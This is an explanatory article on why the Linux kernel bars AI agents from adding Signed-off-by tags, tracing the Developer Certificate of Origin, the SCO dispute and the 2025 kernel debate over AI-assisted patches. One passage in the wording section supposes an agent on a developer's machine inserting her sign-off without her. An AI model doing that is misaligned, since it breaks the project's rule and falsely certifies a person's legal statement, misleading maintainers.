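# Why AI systems cannot add Signed-off-by to Linux kernel patches

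## What does the rule say?

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and manages a computer's memory, processor time and hardware. Anyone with the skill may propose a change to its public source code, and AI systems now write many of these changes. The project accepts AI-written code, but its documentation forbids AI systems to add the "Signed-off-by:" line that every change must carry. In that line, a named person certifies that they have the right to submit the code.

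### How a patch reaches the kernel

A patch is a proposed change to the kernel, consisting of the altered lines of code and a message explaining them. The submitter emails it to a public mailing list for the relevant part of the kernel, where other developers criticise it, often through several versions. If it passes this review, it is accepted by a maintainer, a developer in charge of one part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management. Maintainers collect patches in their own copies of the source code and pass them on, sometimes through another maintainer, to Torvalds.

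According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, only Torvalds can merge patches into the official kernel, but there are too many for him to inspect alone. About 2,000 developers contribute in a year. Of the more than 9,500 patches in one 2011 release, he picked 112 directly. For the rest, he relied on the maintainers, who relied on the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the "chain of trust".

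An accepted patch becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the kernel's history that includes the patch's message. The message ends with tags, single lines such as "Reviewed-by:", which names someone who examined the patch, and "Fixes:", which identifies the earlier commit that introduced the bug. Signed-off-by, or the sign-off, is the tag with legal content. By adding it, a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text which the kernel's guide *Sign your work* summarizes as a statement that the signer wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to pass it on as open-source code.

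The rule on AI went through the same process as any other patch. In December 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, proposed a new 59-line page of documentation. Levin's email has a short explanation, a sign-off and a row of three dashes, followed by notes for reviewers, which stay out of the permanent history, and the change itself, with a plus sign in front of every added line. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, replied, "If nobody screams, I'll apply it before too long." Nobody objected strongly, and Corbet applied the patch two weeks later. The finished commit, Levin's *[PATCH] docs* (2025), has Corbet's sign-off under Levin's. Torvalds merged the patch on February 10, 2026, as the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows, and the rule was released with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

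The rights a submitter needs depend on the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GNU General Public License. It lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the kernel, provided that those who distribute it also pass on the source code on the same terms. Its short name is GPL-2.0-only, where "only" excludes later versions. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel licensing rules* allows a single file to have a different licence if that licence is compatible. The documentation's *Introduction* notes that the kernel has thousands of owners because contributors keep the copyright in their code. No single company or foundation owns the whole kernel and could vouch for it.

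### What an AI agent can do

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, to read files, run commands, edit code and create commits. It can do nearly everything that a kernel patch submitter does. *AI Coding Assistants*, the Linux kernel documentation page that Levin's patch created, now includes a nine-step procedure for agents that look for bugs. The agent reads the project's guidelines, finds a bug and tries to build a reproducer, which is a test that triggers the bug on demand. If the bug isn't real, the agent stops. Otherwise it writes a fix, compiles it, tests it and runs the kernel's checking script on it. It then commits the fix with a detailed message, works out which maintainers should receive it, and states plainly anything it could not build or test.

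The agent has to leave the commit without a sign-off, and it "must never send anything itself". A person has to look at the result, decide whether it is worth a maintainer's time, sign it off, and email it under their own name.

### The wording

The rule itself is brief: "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags." Capitals of this kind are a habit of technical standards, where they mark an absolute prohibition as opposed to advice. A single sentence of justification comes next: "Only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)." After that, the page gives the human submitter four duties:

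- to review all the code that the AI has generated;
- to make sure that the contribution meets the licensing requirements, so that the code is compatible with GPL-2.0-only and the files carry the right SPDX identifiers (standard one-line labels that name a file's licence);
- to add their own Signed-off-by tag, and by doing so certify the DCO;
- to take full responsibility for the contribution.

Because AI agents may not add a sign-off and the kernel does not take patches without one, the human submitter has to add it. The submitter also takes "full" responsibility, so as far as the kernel project is concerned, they cannot hand part of it to the agent or to the company that sells it.

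The rule uses the verb "add", so read literally it forbids an agent to insert the line, whoever's name is on it. Git, the program that most kernel developers use to manage source code, has an option that automatically appends a sign-off with the name and address stored in the developer's settings. An agent working on a developer's machine could use that option to produce a line with the developer's real name. That would still break the rule, because the agent would have added the tag. The bug-fixing procedure also forbids the agent to add a sign-off, and makes no exception for one in somebody else's name.

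The page is for both developers and their software. Levin's patch added a notice to the README, the introductory file at the top of the kernel's source code, to LLMs that they must read and follow the new page before contributing. Levin explained in the patch's message that coding assistants could easily parse the instructions. The rule therefore functions as a prompt for any agent that reads a project's files before starting work. The page sets no penalty for breaking the rule, and it doesn't define "AI agent" or explain the word "legally", on which the whole justification depends.

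### Two versions of one commit message

Suppose that an agent has found and fixed a small memory leak in the driver for a network card. The driver, the agent and the developer in this example are invented. Here is a message that breaks the rule:

```
net: exampledrv: free the receive buffer when setup fails

When setup fails, the driver returns an error without freeing
the receive buffer, so every failed attempt leaks memory.
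Free the buffer before returning.

Fixes: 3f9c1a7b2d4e ("net: exampledrv: add setup routine")
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: PatchAgent <agent@example.com>
```

And here is one that keeps it, provided that Maria Keller added the last line herself:

```
net: exampledrv: free the receive buffer when setup fails

When setup fails, the driver returns an error without freeing
the receive buffer, so every failed attempt leaks memory.
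Free the buffer before returning.

Fixes: 3f9c1a7b2d4e ("net: exampledrv: add setup routine")
Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Maria Keller <maria.keller@example.org>
```

The top line is the same in both. It names the part of the kernel (networking, then the driver) and sums up the change, and it becomes the subject of the email. The paragraph below it describes the problem and the solution. An agent may write all of this. The bug-fixing procedure also requires the agent to write the Fixes line, which points to the commit that introduced the leak.

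The "Assisted-by: LLM" line discloses that an AI tool helped. Without it, the upper message would still break the rule on sign-offs and the lower one would still follow it.

The last line of the upper message has a program's name where the certifying person's should be, so no one has certified anything. If the code turned out to belong to somebody else, there would be an address to write to, but nobody would have vouched for the patch. In the lower message, Keller has certified the DCO for code she did not write, and has taken on the four duties by doing so. A maintainer who accepts her patch will add their own sign-off below hers, as Corbet did below Levin's.

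However, if the agent had typed Keller's name and address without her, the result would be identical to the lower message. A maintainer can easily spot "PatchAgent", but has to take on trust that Keller added the line herself and read the code before she did.

### What the rule leaves open to AI-written code

The rule bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags, but code from an AI system must still carry one to enter the kernel. Some press coverage in April 2026 made the rule sound different, and readers could wrongly conclude that such code may not carry the tag at all. Levin's first draft, *[PATCH] README*, was perhaps clearer on this than the final text: "The human submitting AI-assisted code is responsible for the Signed-off-by certification."

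A companion page, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers contributions in which a tool created a meaningful part of the content. Its examples include a sorting function written by a chatbot and an entire source file drafted by a coding assistant and then cleaned up by a person. For such patches, the guidelines refer contributors to the existing DCO, whose rules, according to the page, have already covered many tool-generated contributions. Contributors may submit these patches, but a maintainer may still reject them outright.

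Other projects ban the code itself. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, has refused all AI-generated contributions since 2024, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The kernel accepts AI-generated code, and by November 2026 Torvalds was crediting AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. The rule required a person to sign off on each of those fixes.

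The other misreading is that Assisted-by replaces Signed-off-by on AI-written patches. These patches needed both tags, Assisted-by for disclosure and Signed-off-by for certification, and the person's duty to sign off was there from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot* described the guidelines as barring agents from the sign-off and "requiring instead" the new tag. That is close to correct for what the agent itself had to write. Under the bug-fixing procedure in the September 2026 copy of *AI Coding Assistants*, agents had to leave out Signed-off-by and include Assisted-by.

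Neowin's *Linux kernel allows AI-assisted code as long as you follow these rules* introduced a smaller confusion by reserving the sign-off for "human reviewers". Reviewers use a separate tag, Reviewed-by. A July 2026 commit to the Linux kernel documentation, for example, has three Reviewed-by lines and two Acked-by lines from developers who approved of the change. Its only two sign-offs are from Lorenzo Stoakes, who submitted the patch, and Corbet, who accepted it.

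Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the maintainers decided in October 2026 to stop requiring Assisted-by. If that tag had replaced the sign-off, AI-written patches would now have neither. The page no longer has a section on the tag, but it still has the ban on agents' sign-offs and the four duties, word for word as Levin proposed them.

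## What does a Signed-off-by line certify, and why does the kernel ask for it?

A person who signs off a patch certifies that they have the right to submit it under the kernel's licence, and agrees that their name will stay publicly attached to it indefinitely. Torvalds introduced the line in 2004 because a software company was claiming in court that it owned parts of Linux, and the kernel developers had poor records for disputing the claim.

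### The SCO dispute

In 2003 the SCO Group, an American company with a business in the older operating system Unix, began a series of legal disputes with companies that sold or used Linux. SCO alleged that IBM had contributed code to the kernel in breach of its Unix contracts, and that the kernel contained SCO's own code. SCO eventually lost. A US court confirmed in 2010 that another company, Novell, owned the Unix copyrights, and by 2011 SCO was bankrupt. In 2021 IBM paid SCO's bankruptcy trustee $14.25 million to end their remaining litigation. WRAL TechWire reported that, in return, the SCO side gave up any allegation that Linux violated its Unix rights.

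In May 2004, Torvalds complained in *Linus on documenting patch provenance* (2004) that SCO had claimed code he had written more than a decade earlier. Developers had been good at refuting such claims, but they had to search mailing-list archives from 1992 to do it. One disputed file, ctype.h, classifies characters as letters, digits and other types. The best evidence that it was original was that its first version had "horrible bugs", which code copied from a finished product was unlikely to contain. Torvalds did not want to depend on old bugs as evidence again in ten years, so he proposed that developers start recording the path each patch had taken.

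The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2021), in *The Developer Certificate of Origin is Not a Contributor License Agreement*, describes SCO's complaint as one about provenance. SCO argued that contributors had no right to contribute the code at all, not that they had chosen the wrong licence. It could argue this because nobody had a written record of where every line came from, and other companies could have done the same. According to eWeek's *Torvalds Changes How Code Can Be Contributed to Linux* (2004), people also worried that stolen code from Microsoft or Cisco might end up in Linux, and one firm was already selling insurance against open-source legal claims.

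### The chain of trust

The kernel's change logs already recorded where patches came from fairly well. Torvalds also wanted them to name everyone who had handled a patch between its author and himself. By then, most patches reached him through maintainers, and he wrote that he had "no clue" about many parts of the kernel. If a patch caused a bug, he wanted to know which maintainer had accepted it, since the original developer might have left.

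He also argued that developers trust each other one step at a time. When a patch arrived by email, he could see only who had sent it to him. If Andrew Morton, then the maintainer of the 2.6 kernel, sent him a stranger's patch, Torvalds trusted it because it came from Morton, who had his own reasons to trust whoever had sent it to him. Each developer knows the "next hop", but often nobody knows everyone in the chain. If everyone in the chain signs, an outsider can follow it. This is why Torvalds called the chain "mostly more important than the actual originator".

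J. Bruce Fields, another developer, asked what questions the new record was supposed to answer. Torvalds (2004), in *Explicitly documenting patch submission*, replied with an example. If developers trace strange behaviour to one change, they need the people who approved it as well as the person who wrote it, because the approvers usually know why the code went in and which problems they saw or missed. He added that he had deliberately chosen a technical example, but that the same logic applied to any other concern about the code. A reader of LWN, the Linux news site that published the proposal, compared the sign-offs to the chain of custody in an investigation. If one contributor turned out to have copied an employer's code, developers could look up everything else that person had touched.

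Fields also asked whether someone who resends another developer's forgotten patch unchanged has to sign it. Torvalds said yes, partly to give credit, because he thought looking after patches was at least as important as writing them. A sign-off has therefore always covered passing on a patch as well as writing one. He admitted that it hardly matters legally who made a spelling fix or an obvious one-line change, but he still preferred people to sign everything so that nobody had to judge each case.

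Davide Libenzi suggested that nobody needed to add a line, because sending in a patch could count as agreeing to the certificate, much as using a program counts as accepting its licence. Torvalds refused. He conceded that contributors had already been implying that they knew the licence and had the right to release their code under it, but he wanted each of them to state this explicitly, with their name attached.

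Two days after Torvalds's email, the Open Source Development Labs (OSDL, 2004), an industry consortium that employed both Torvalds and Morton, announced that the two had adopted the proposal. "It's like signing your own work," Torvalds said in the announcement. He added the certificate to the kernel's documentation on June 1. Trevor (2012), in *Streamlining Developer's Certificate of Origin, Signed-off-by tag*, pointed out that neither this commit nor the one that revised the certificate in 2005 had a sign-off.

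### The four clauses

The tag contains only a name and an address. The DCO, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* reproduces in full, sets out what the signer certifies. The current version, 1.1, has four clauses. At least one of (a), (b) and (c) must be true of the patch, and according to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the signer does not have to specify which. Clause (d) applies to every signer.

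Clause (a) covers the signer's own work. The signer certifies that they created the contribution "in whole or in part" and that they have the right to submit it under the open-source licence "indicated in the file". Someone who wrote the code may still lack that right. If a programmer writes a driver at work, the employer usually owns the copyright, so the programmer needs permission before signing. The clause assumes a human author, and it fits AI-written code awkwardly if nobody holds copyright in that code.

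Clause (b) covers work based on someone else's. The signer certifies that the earlier work is, "to the best of my knowledge", under an appropriate open-source licence, and that this licence gives them the right to submit the work, with or without their own changes. They must submit it under the same licence unless they have permission to use another. A developer who adapts a driver from another free operating system would rely on this clause, after checking that the driver's licence is compatible with the kernel's.

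Only clause (b) includes the phrase "to the best of my knowledge". On a plain reading, it protects a signer who had good reason to think the earlier code was under an appropriate open source license but was wrong. Clause (a) has no such qualifier, presumably because people are expected to know what they wrote.

Clause (c) covers passing on someone else's patch. The signer certifies that they received it directly from "some other person" who had certified (a), (b) or (c), and that they have not modified it. That person may also have certified (c), so the chain can be any length, but the first person in it must have certified (a) or (b). Clause (c) can't cover a patch that comes straight from an AI agent, because no person has certified it yet. One LWN reader thought the clause contained a mistake, because maintainers often alter the patches they take. Another reader answered that a maintainer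 who alters a patch has to certify (a) or (b) for the result.

The clauses leave at least one gap, which Yarroll (2004) describes in *Explicitly documenting patch submission*. He submitted patches for the company TimeSys and sometimes had to post colleagues' unpublished code. He hadn't written the code, so (a) did not fit. His permission to publish it came from the company rather than an open-source licence, so (b) did not fit either. He suggested loosening (b), but its wording is the same today. The obvious solution is for the colleague to sign off first, inside the company, so that the person who posts the code can rely on (c).

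### Privacy and version 1.1

Version 1.0 ended with clause (c), and clause (d) resulted from an argument about email addresses. In November 2004 Russell King, who maintained the kernel's code for ARM processors, objected that putting a contributor's personal address on a website or into the kernel's version-control system meant publishing personal data outside the European Union. He thought this was a problem under the UK's Data Protection Act, and told a critic to find someone else to merge patches.

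The argument resumed in May 2005, in a mailing-list thread originally about a serial-port chip. Kernel developer Alan Cox wanted contributors to agree explicitly to the project keeping a public record of their names and addresses. Torvalds (2005), in *When we detect that a 16550 was in fact part of a…*, preferred to add a privacy note to the documentation and leave the certificate unchanged. To him, a sign-off meant only that someone had been involved and had the right to pass changes on, and the public record was "really a different issue".

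Cox replied in the same thread that a note would not help. European privacy law is "opt-in", so people have to agree actively, and a notice in a document probably doesn't count. The DCO does count, because nobody can submit a change without actively agreeing to it.

Three weeks later, Torvalds (2005) added clause (d) to the certificate in *Update DCO ("signoff") rules to 1.1*, changing nothing else except the version number. Under the new clause, the signer understands and agrees that the project and the contribution are public, that a record of the contribution, including any personal information in it, will exist indefinitely, and that others may redistribute it. The signer thus gives consent, in addition to vouching for facts about the code under the other clauses. The Linux Foundation now also recommends clause (d) as helpful under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took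 effect long after Cox's objection.

### One patch, three signers

In this invented example, Ana Ruiz notices that the driver for a temperature sensor reports nonsense while the sensor restarts. She writes a fix in her own time and sends it to the mailing list, where nobody picks it up. A month later Tomas Berg, whose computer has the same fault, finds her patch, extends it to a second sensor and sends it again. Priya Nair, the maintainer, accepts Berg's version as it stands. The message in the kernel's history then looks like this:

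```
hwmon: examplesensor: reject readings during a restart

The sensor returns 0xffff while it restarts, and the driver
reports this value as a temperature. Return an error instead.

Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana.ruiz@example.org>
[tomas: handle the second sensor as well]
Signed-off-by: Tomas Berg <tomas.berg@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Priya Nair <priya.nair@example.net>
```

Ruiz relies on clause (a) because she wrote the fix herself and, we assume, her employment contract gives her employer no claim to it. Berg relies on clause (b) because Ruiz's patch is earlier work under the kernel's licence, which allows him to change it and submit the result on the same terms. He could also rely on (a), since he created part of what he is sending, and nobody will ask him which clause he meant. Nair can rely on clause (c) because she has changed nothing.

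According to the Linux kernel documentation, sign-offs should appear in the order in which people handled the patch, and the first one identifies its main author. If Ruiz and Berg had written the patch together, both would have needed to sign off, and the second would also have needed a Co-developed-by line to show that they were an author rather than someone who only passed the patch on.

Now suppose a company writes to Nair and shows that Ruiz copied the fix from its proprietary driver. Ruiz's certification was false. Berg's may well have been honest, because he vouched for the licence of Ruiz's work only to the best of his knowledge. Nair certified that she had received the patch from someone who had signed it and that she had not altered it, and both statements are still true. The developers still have to remove the code, but they know whom to ask and can search the history for Ruiz's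 other patches.

### Why a licence is not enough

Each kernel file carries a label that names its licence, but only the copyright owner, or someone acting with the owner's permission, can license the code. If a programmer pastes in an employer's secret code without permission and puts "GPL-2.0-only" at the top, nobody receives a licence to that code.

According to Mitchell, a careful user of free software wants the code, the licence terms, evidence that somebody applied those terms to the code, and evidence that they had the legal power to do so. In the kernel, the GPL provides the terms and the licence itself. The DCO covers the legal power, and signing every patch creates the record. Because the copyright is spread over thousands of contributors, or their employers or clients, each patch needs its own evidence.

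The certificate refers to the licence in the file but, as the Linux Foundation points out, contains no words that grant one. The project receives the same rights in a contribution that it passes on to everyone else. Strictly speaking, whether signing off a patch licenses it is an open legal question, although someone who signed off a patch and then sued its users for copying it would probably struggle in court.

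Mitchell argues that adopting the certificate without the process around it "achieves next to nothing". The DCO has still spread widely. The OpenInfra Foundation's projects switched to it in July 2025 to make contributing easier for newcomers, according to the foundation's *Transition from CLA to DCO*.

### Copyright assignment

Torvalds could have copied an older and stricter system. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the organisation behind the GNU project, asked contributors to transfer their copyright to it. In 2004, several LWN readers commenting on *Linus on documenting patch provenance* thought the kernel should do the same. According to their comments, contributors at the time signed papers once, and the FSF granted them back the right to use their code in any way, including in proprietary programs. Changes of fewer than about 15 lines needed no papers.

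A reader posting as JoeBuck argued that the transfer mattered less than the disclaimer the FSF requested from the contributor's employer, which kept the company from later claiming that it owned the work. When a contributor changed jobs, the new employer had to sign as well. The kernel has no equivalent. An employee who signs off under clause (a) gives only their own word about what the employer allows, so the FSF's evidence is clearly better on this point.

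Corbet, who ran LWN, replied that assignment and provenance are separate issues. A person can sign over code that was never theirs, so a project has to check where the code came from either way. He also saw the kernel's scattered ownership as an advantage, because it prevents anyone from forcing a different licence on the kernel. Mitchell thinks a permanent licence has a drawback, since a court might one day read the GPL in a way that makes a new version necessary.

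Paperwork was also a concern. Someone who spots a typo in a driver may only ever send one patch, and won't mail forms to a foundation first. Torvalds, who had worked for a company whose lawyers vetted contributions, wrote that FSF-style copyright assignment made the delays from such vetting about a million times worse.

Contributor licence agreements, or CLAs, are a compromise between the two systems. Under the Apache Foundation's version, which many companies have copied, contributors keep their copyright but sign a document granting the foundation a broad licence. They also promise to notify the foundation if they learn that a statement they made about their rights was inaccurate. The DCO's text does not require a signer who discovers a problem years later to report it.

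### What a sign-off doesn't do

The Linux Foundation describes the DCO as a one-way statement by the contributor. A sign-off transfers no rights, and it creates no contract because no one else agrees to anything in return.

It also contains no indemnity, which is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. One LWN reader recalled that the FSF's papers had included one, and did not want to be personally responsible for the FSF's losses if a company like SCO sued it. A kernel contributor doesn't take on that risk by signing, but the owner of copied code can still sue the person who copied it, whether or not that person signed anything.

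A sign-off is a line of ordinary text, not a cryptographic signature, and anyone can type anyone's name in it. Arjan van de Ven asked whether developers could file a cryptographic key once and declare that every patch signed with it came under the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Torvalds did not want to maintain a store of certificates. His deeper objection was that a cryptographic signature is valid only for the exact text signed, while patches change on their way through the maintainers, so the author would have to sign again after every small correction.

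In 2004 Torvalds was happy for two developers to use such signatures between themselves. They could agree privately that one would add the other's sign-off line to any patch that arrived with a valid signature. So he did not insist that people type their own sign-offs, as long as they had authorised the line and the recipient could tell that they had.

He didn't know of anyone who had tried to forge a sign-off. The recipient of a patch usually knows the sender, so a forger would have to imitate a developer's way of working as well as their address. A recipient who doesn't know the sender has to check the patch carefully anyway. This argument is reasonable for regular contributors but weaker for newcomers, whose habits nobody knows. A careful check of the code also won't reveal who owns it.

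The line also does not prove who wrote the patch. Torvalds wrote in the original proposal, "This is not about proving authorship - it's about documenting the process."

### Its weight as evidence

The kernel developer Theodore Ts'o recalled that lawyers had a good deal of input into the DCO, to make sure it would work in several legal systems. Hamano (2025) quoted and endorsed his message in *SubmittingPatches*. It is still uncertain whether a project or a user could enforce a one-line sign-off against the person who made it. Mitchell leaves open whether adding the line legally applies the certificate to the code in the commit, which he calls a fundamentally legal question.

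His practical test is to imagine a lawyer's letter accusing a project of using stolen code, and ask what the project would attach to its reply. The kernel project can attach the commit, which names each person who vouched for the patch. This is evidence that those people claimed to have the right to submit it and that the project asked them to make that claim, but not that the claim was true. Good faith does not generally make copying lawful, though it may affect what a court orders.

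The closest thing to a court test comes from Germany, where two kernel developers tried to use the project's records to prove that they owned code. One of them, Patrick McHardy, had sent warning letters to many companies that broke the terms of the GPL, and he took one company, Geniatech, to court in Cologne. He claimed to have written about 50,000 lines and submitted a CD of change logs. Marcus von Welser, who was Geniatech's lawyer, says in *Opposing the Monetization of Linux* that the appeal court indicated at a hearing in March 2018 that this was not enough. McHardy had not shown which parts he had changed, whether those changes were original enough for copyright, or whether Geniatech's products contained them. He withdrew his application, so the court never gave a judgment.

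Christoph Hellwig sued the software company VMware over kernel code in one of its products. The Hamburg court dismissed his case in 2016 because he had not identified which lines in the product were his (Peterson, *GPL enforcement action in Hellwig v. VMware dismissed, with an appeal expected*). The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supported the lawsuit, wrote that the kernel's public history did not satisfy the court's rules of evidence (*Hellwig Announces He Will Appeal VMware Ruling After Evidentiary Set Back*, 2016). A higher court dismissed his appeal in 2019, again for lack of proof. Hellwig (2019) called its requirements "extraordinarily high".

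Neither case was decided on the DCO. Both men were trying to prove that they owned code, while the sign-off is meant to help the project when an outsider claims to own its code. Peterson, a lawyer at Red Hat, also cautions that the Hamburg ruling has little force as a precedent, even in Germany. Still, the cases suggest that a court may want much more than names in a commit history to accept that someone owns particular lines. For the kernel's own defence, a sign-off is probably most useful for identifying people who can explain where the code came from and perhaps produce better evidence.

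### Whose name goes on the line

A sign-off helps trace a patch only if it identifies a real person, so kernel maintainers have never wanted anonymous sign-offs. In 2006 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, changed the instructions to require a real name and rule out pseudonyms. He argued in the commit message that the DCO "does not mean anything" if anonymous people can contribute.

In February 2023 Torvalds replaced "your real name" with "a known identity" in the kernel's sign-off instructions. In the commit, *Documentation*, he explained that the sign-off had to be something developers "could check back with", and that the kernel had always accepted nicknames despite the wording. The instructions had said "sorry, no pseudonyms" for some 17 years. Kroah-Hartman approved the new text. The change left other projects that had copied the kernel's rule with a stricter one than the kernel's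 own. A contributor to OpenWrt, which makes router software, argued in *Real name vs. known identity in contributions* that the project's real-name requirement was out of date for this reason.

The kernel's documentation doesn't define "known identity". The Git project, which uses the same certificate, spelled out its own version in 2025. Its revised *SubmittingPatches* allows a pseudonym if the name and email address are "distinctive, identifying, and not misleading". The stated aim is to be able to contact the contributor if questions arise. Another reason to refuse anonymous patches, Ts'o said during that discussion, is that the contributor might be working for an organisation under US sanctions and trying to get round them.

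Companies write much of the kernel, but individual employees sign off on the patches. In 2015 a developer asked whether colleagues who valued their privacy could use a dummy account or a shared company address. Kroah-Hartman refused both. He wrote that kernel development is done "on an individual basis, while being supported by companies", and that if people would not put their names on their code, he assumed something was wrong with it.

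The person who signs for a company need not have written the code. Some companies have a release manager who approves everything they release, and Torvalds designed the procedure to let this person sign. In 2004, Andi Kleen pointed out that some companies tried hard to keep their developers' names secret. Torvalds replied that the original author might have signed off internally, and that an outside maintainer would neither know nor care. The first public sign-off is then the release manager's, although the kernel's instructions treat the first sign-off line as a sign of authorship.

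Yarroll's company authorised several people to release different kinds of work. He asked whether he could add a reference number, "under TS00062", to his sign-off so that it could be traced to the vice-president who had approved the release. The Linux kernel documentation allows extra tags for internal company procedures, though the project ignores them. The company can keep its own record of who approved what, but the sign-off still needs a person's name.

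## How was the rule made, and what has changed since?

Sasha Levin's first proposed guidelines for AI coding assistants, in July 2025, already barred an AI from signing off a patch. Hardly anyone has disputed that part since. Kernel developers argued much more about whether people must disclose that they used an AI. The documentation released in April 2026 asked them to disclose it with the Assisted-by tag, but the maintainers abandoned the tag six months later.

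### An AI-written patch in Linux 6.15

In June 2025, Levin gave a talk on LLMs in kernel work at the Open Source Summit North America. One of his examples was a patch merged into Linux 6.15 under his name. An LLM had written the whole patch, including the commit message, as Corbet reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025). Levin had reviewed and tested the code.

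The change moved some code between two of the kernel's interfaces for hash tables, which are structures for looking things up quickly. The old code gave the table's size as 128. The new interface takes the size as an exponent of two, so the model wrote 7, because 128 is 2^7, and removed a step that was no longer needed. Levin said LLMs were good at small, well-defined jobs like this one but could not yet write a new device driver.

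Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, did not know that an LLM had written it until he read about it on LWN. He said so a month later in the discussion of Gilbert's *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), adding that if he had known, he would have examined the patch more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake in it.

Levin had not broken any rule. He had signed off the patch himself, as he would have with code he had typed, and the documentation did not require him to mention an AI. The patch would satisfy most of today's rule, since a person reviewed the code, signed it off and took responsibility for it. Rostedt complained that nobody had told him about the AI, not about the sign-off.

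### Generated-by and Co-developed-by

On July 24, 2025, David Alan Gilbert proposed a new tag for patches written in substantial part by an automated system. The submitter would add a line such as "Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3" and, where possible, include the prompt. The tag would cover LLMs as well as older tools like Coccinelle, which rewrites code using patterns a developer specifies. Gilbert took no position on whether using AI was a good idea. He thought people worried about copyright should be able to trace AI-written code, and that having to declare an AI might make people check its output more carefully. Developers could also look up everything a tool had written if it turned out to be bad at a certain kind of check. Some other projects ban AI-written code, so they would need to know before borrowing any from the kernel.

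Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's servers and development tools, opposed the tag. He argued that the kernel had always accepted automatically generated code and documentation without one, and that a tool's name means little if nobody knows how the submitter used it. He wanted the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Cover letters stay in the mailing-list archives, but their text doesn't normally become part of the commits. Kees Cook, another senior developer, agreed with him at first and asked what anyone would do with the tag.

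Rostedt suggested treating an AI as another developer, and crediting it whenever a human who had helped as much would get credit. But a second author credited with Co-developed-by must also add a Signed-off-by. Cook wrote out these tags for an LLM, giving it the email address "not@human.with.legal.standing". He thought the result was "not good", because it implied a certification from something that "can't and hasn't acknowledged the DCO". The documentation now justifies the rule in a single sentence, which gives much the same reason.

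Levin proposed a series of patches with configuration files and guidelines for coding assistants, which Corbet described in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025). Levin wanted to use Co-developed-by for the AI, but said the AI should leave out the sign-off that normally goes with it. The ban therefore started as an exception to the kernel's existing instructions for co-authors, because an agent that followed them would have signed off.

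In Gilbert's thread, Levin also suggested that developers still sign off themselves but list their tools after their names, so that "Signed-off-by: John Doe" would be followed by tool names and versions, from the compiler to Claude Code. He doubted that anyone could say which tools were worth mentioning. Clippy, a checker for the programming language Rust, prints corrected code with its warnings and can insert the corrections itself, so it was unclear whether a developer who used it would have to credit it. Autocompletion had the same problem, since it could mean anything from finishing a variable's name to writing a whole function from a comment.

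Levin tried Co-developed-by on a real patch, which amused Andrew Morton, who had apparently missed the discussion. David Hildenbrand replied that a new tag such as Assisted-by would be more appropriate. Ryabitsev had made the same suggestion, and that name was adopted.

### Calls for a policy

Kernel developer Vlastimil Babka called Levin's patches "premature". He wanted rules for people before anyone configured their tools, and he feared that merging the configuration files alone would lead the public to think the kernel now officially accepted AI-written patches. Lorenzo Stoakes, another developer, also asked for an official policy first and wanted the maintainers to discuss it at their December summit.

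Others worried about the amount of work. Hildenbrand expected to meet contributors who could not explain their patches and would paste his questions into the tool that had written the patches. He pointed to QEMU, a program that emulates computers, whose developers had more or less banned AI-written contributions. Al Viro called LLMs "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending in machine-generated patches they did not understand.

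Cook argued that a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the kernel decided, so he preferred a policy that encouraged them to be open about it. Levin answered the calls for a policy by saying that the kernel already accepted code from agents on the same terms as code from people, and that this was its policy. He wanted to work out what else the kernel should require.

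By August most of the developers in the discussion favoured recording AI use in the patch. Cook had changed his mind and now supported a tag, because it would help if someone needed to find every patch that a particular tool had written. Rostedt thought it could reveal patterns in a tool's bugs, and Laurent Pinchart thought it would help with any copyright problem. Jakub Kicinski still disagreed, because he thought the information only mattered during review and that putting it in the permanent history was "just free advertising" for the companies that sell the tools. The developers had not settled how much AI help would require disclosure, although Rostedt suggested, as a rule of thumb, that developers should disclose the AI if it creates any algorithm for them.

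There was little disagreement about responsibility. "AI doesn't send patches on its own - humans do," Levin wrote, and whoever sent a patch would be responsible for it. Viro wanted every patch to come from someone who could handle active questioning about it, wherever the code had come from. Rostedt proposed documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it, which the DCO does not require. In Corbet's account of these weeks, nobody argues that an AI should be able to sign off on patches.

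### The 2025 Maintainers Summit

The Maintainers Summit is a yearly meeting of a small group of senior kernel maintainers. The 2025 summit took place in Tokyo on December 10, and AI tools were the first topic. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) has a detailed account.

Levin opened with the points on which he saw agreement: people are accountable for their patches whether or not they used an LLM, patches a machine produced with no human involvement are not welcome, maintainers may refuse any machine-generated contribution, and submitters should disclose their tools "in some manner". Rostedt said LLMs might raise legal concerns that other tools did not. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that the existing sign-off process should cover the legal side. Rostedt accepted that the submitter was responsible, but asked what would happen if a court ruled against a model years after the kernel had accepted its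 code.

Torvalds thought the discussion focused too much on AI-written code, since the kernel had received so little of it that any problems were still hypothetical. When Christian Brauner asked who in the room used LLMs for coding, about four developers raised their hands. Torvalds was more interested in reviews by LLMs, some of which had impressed him.

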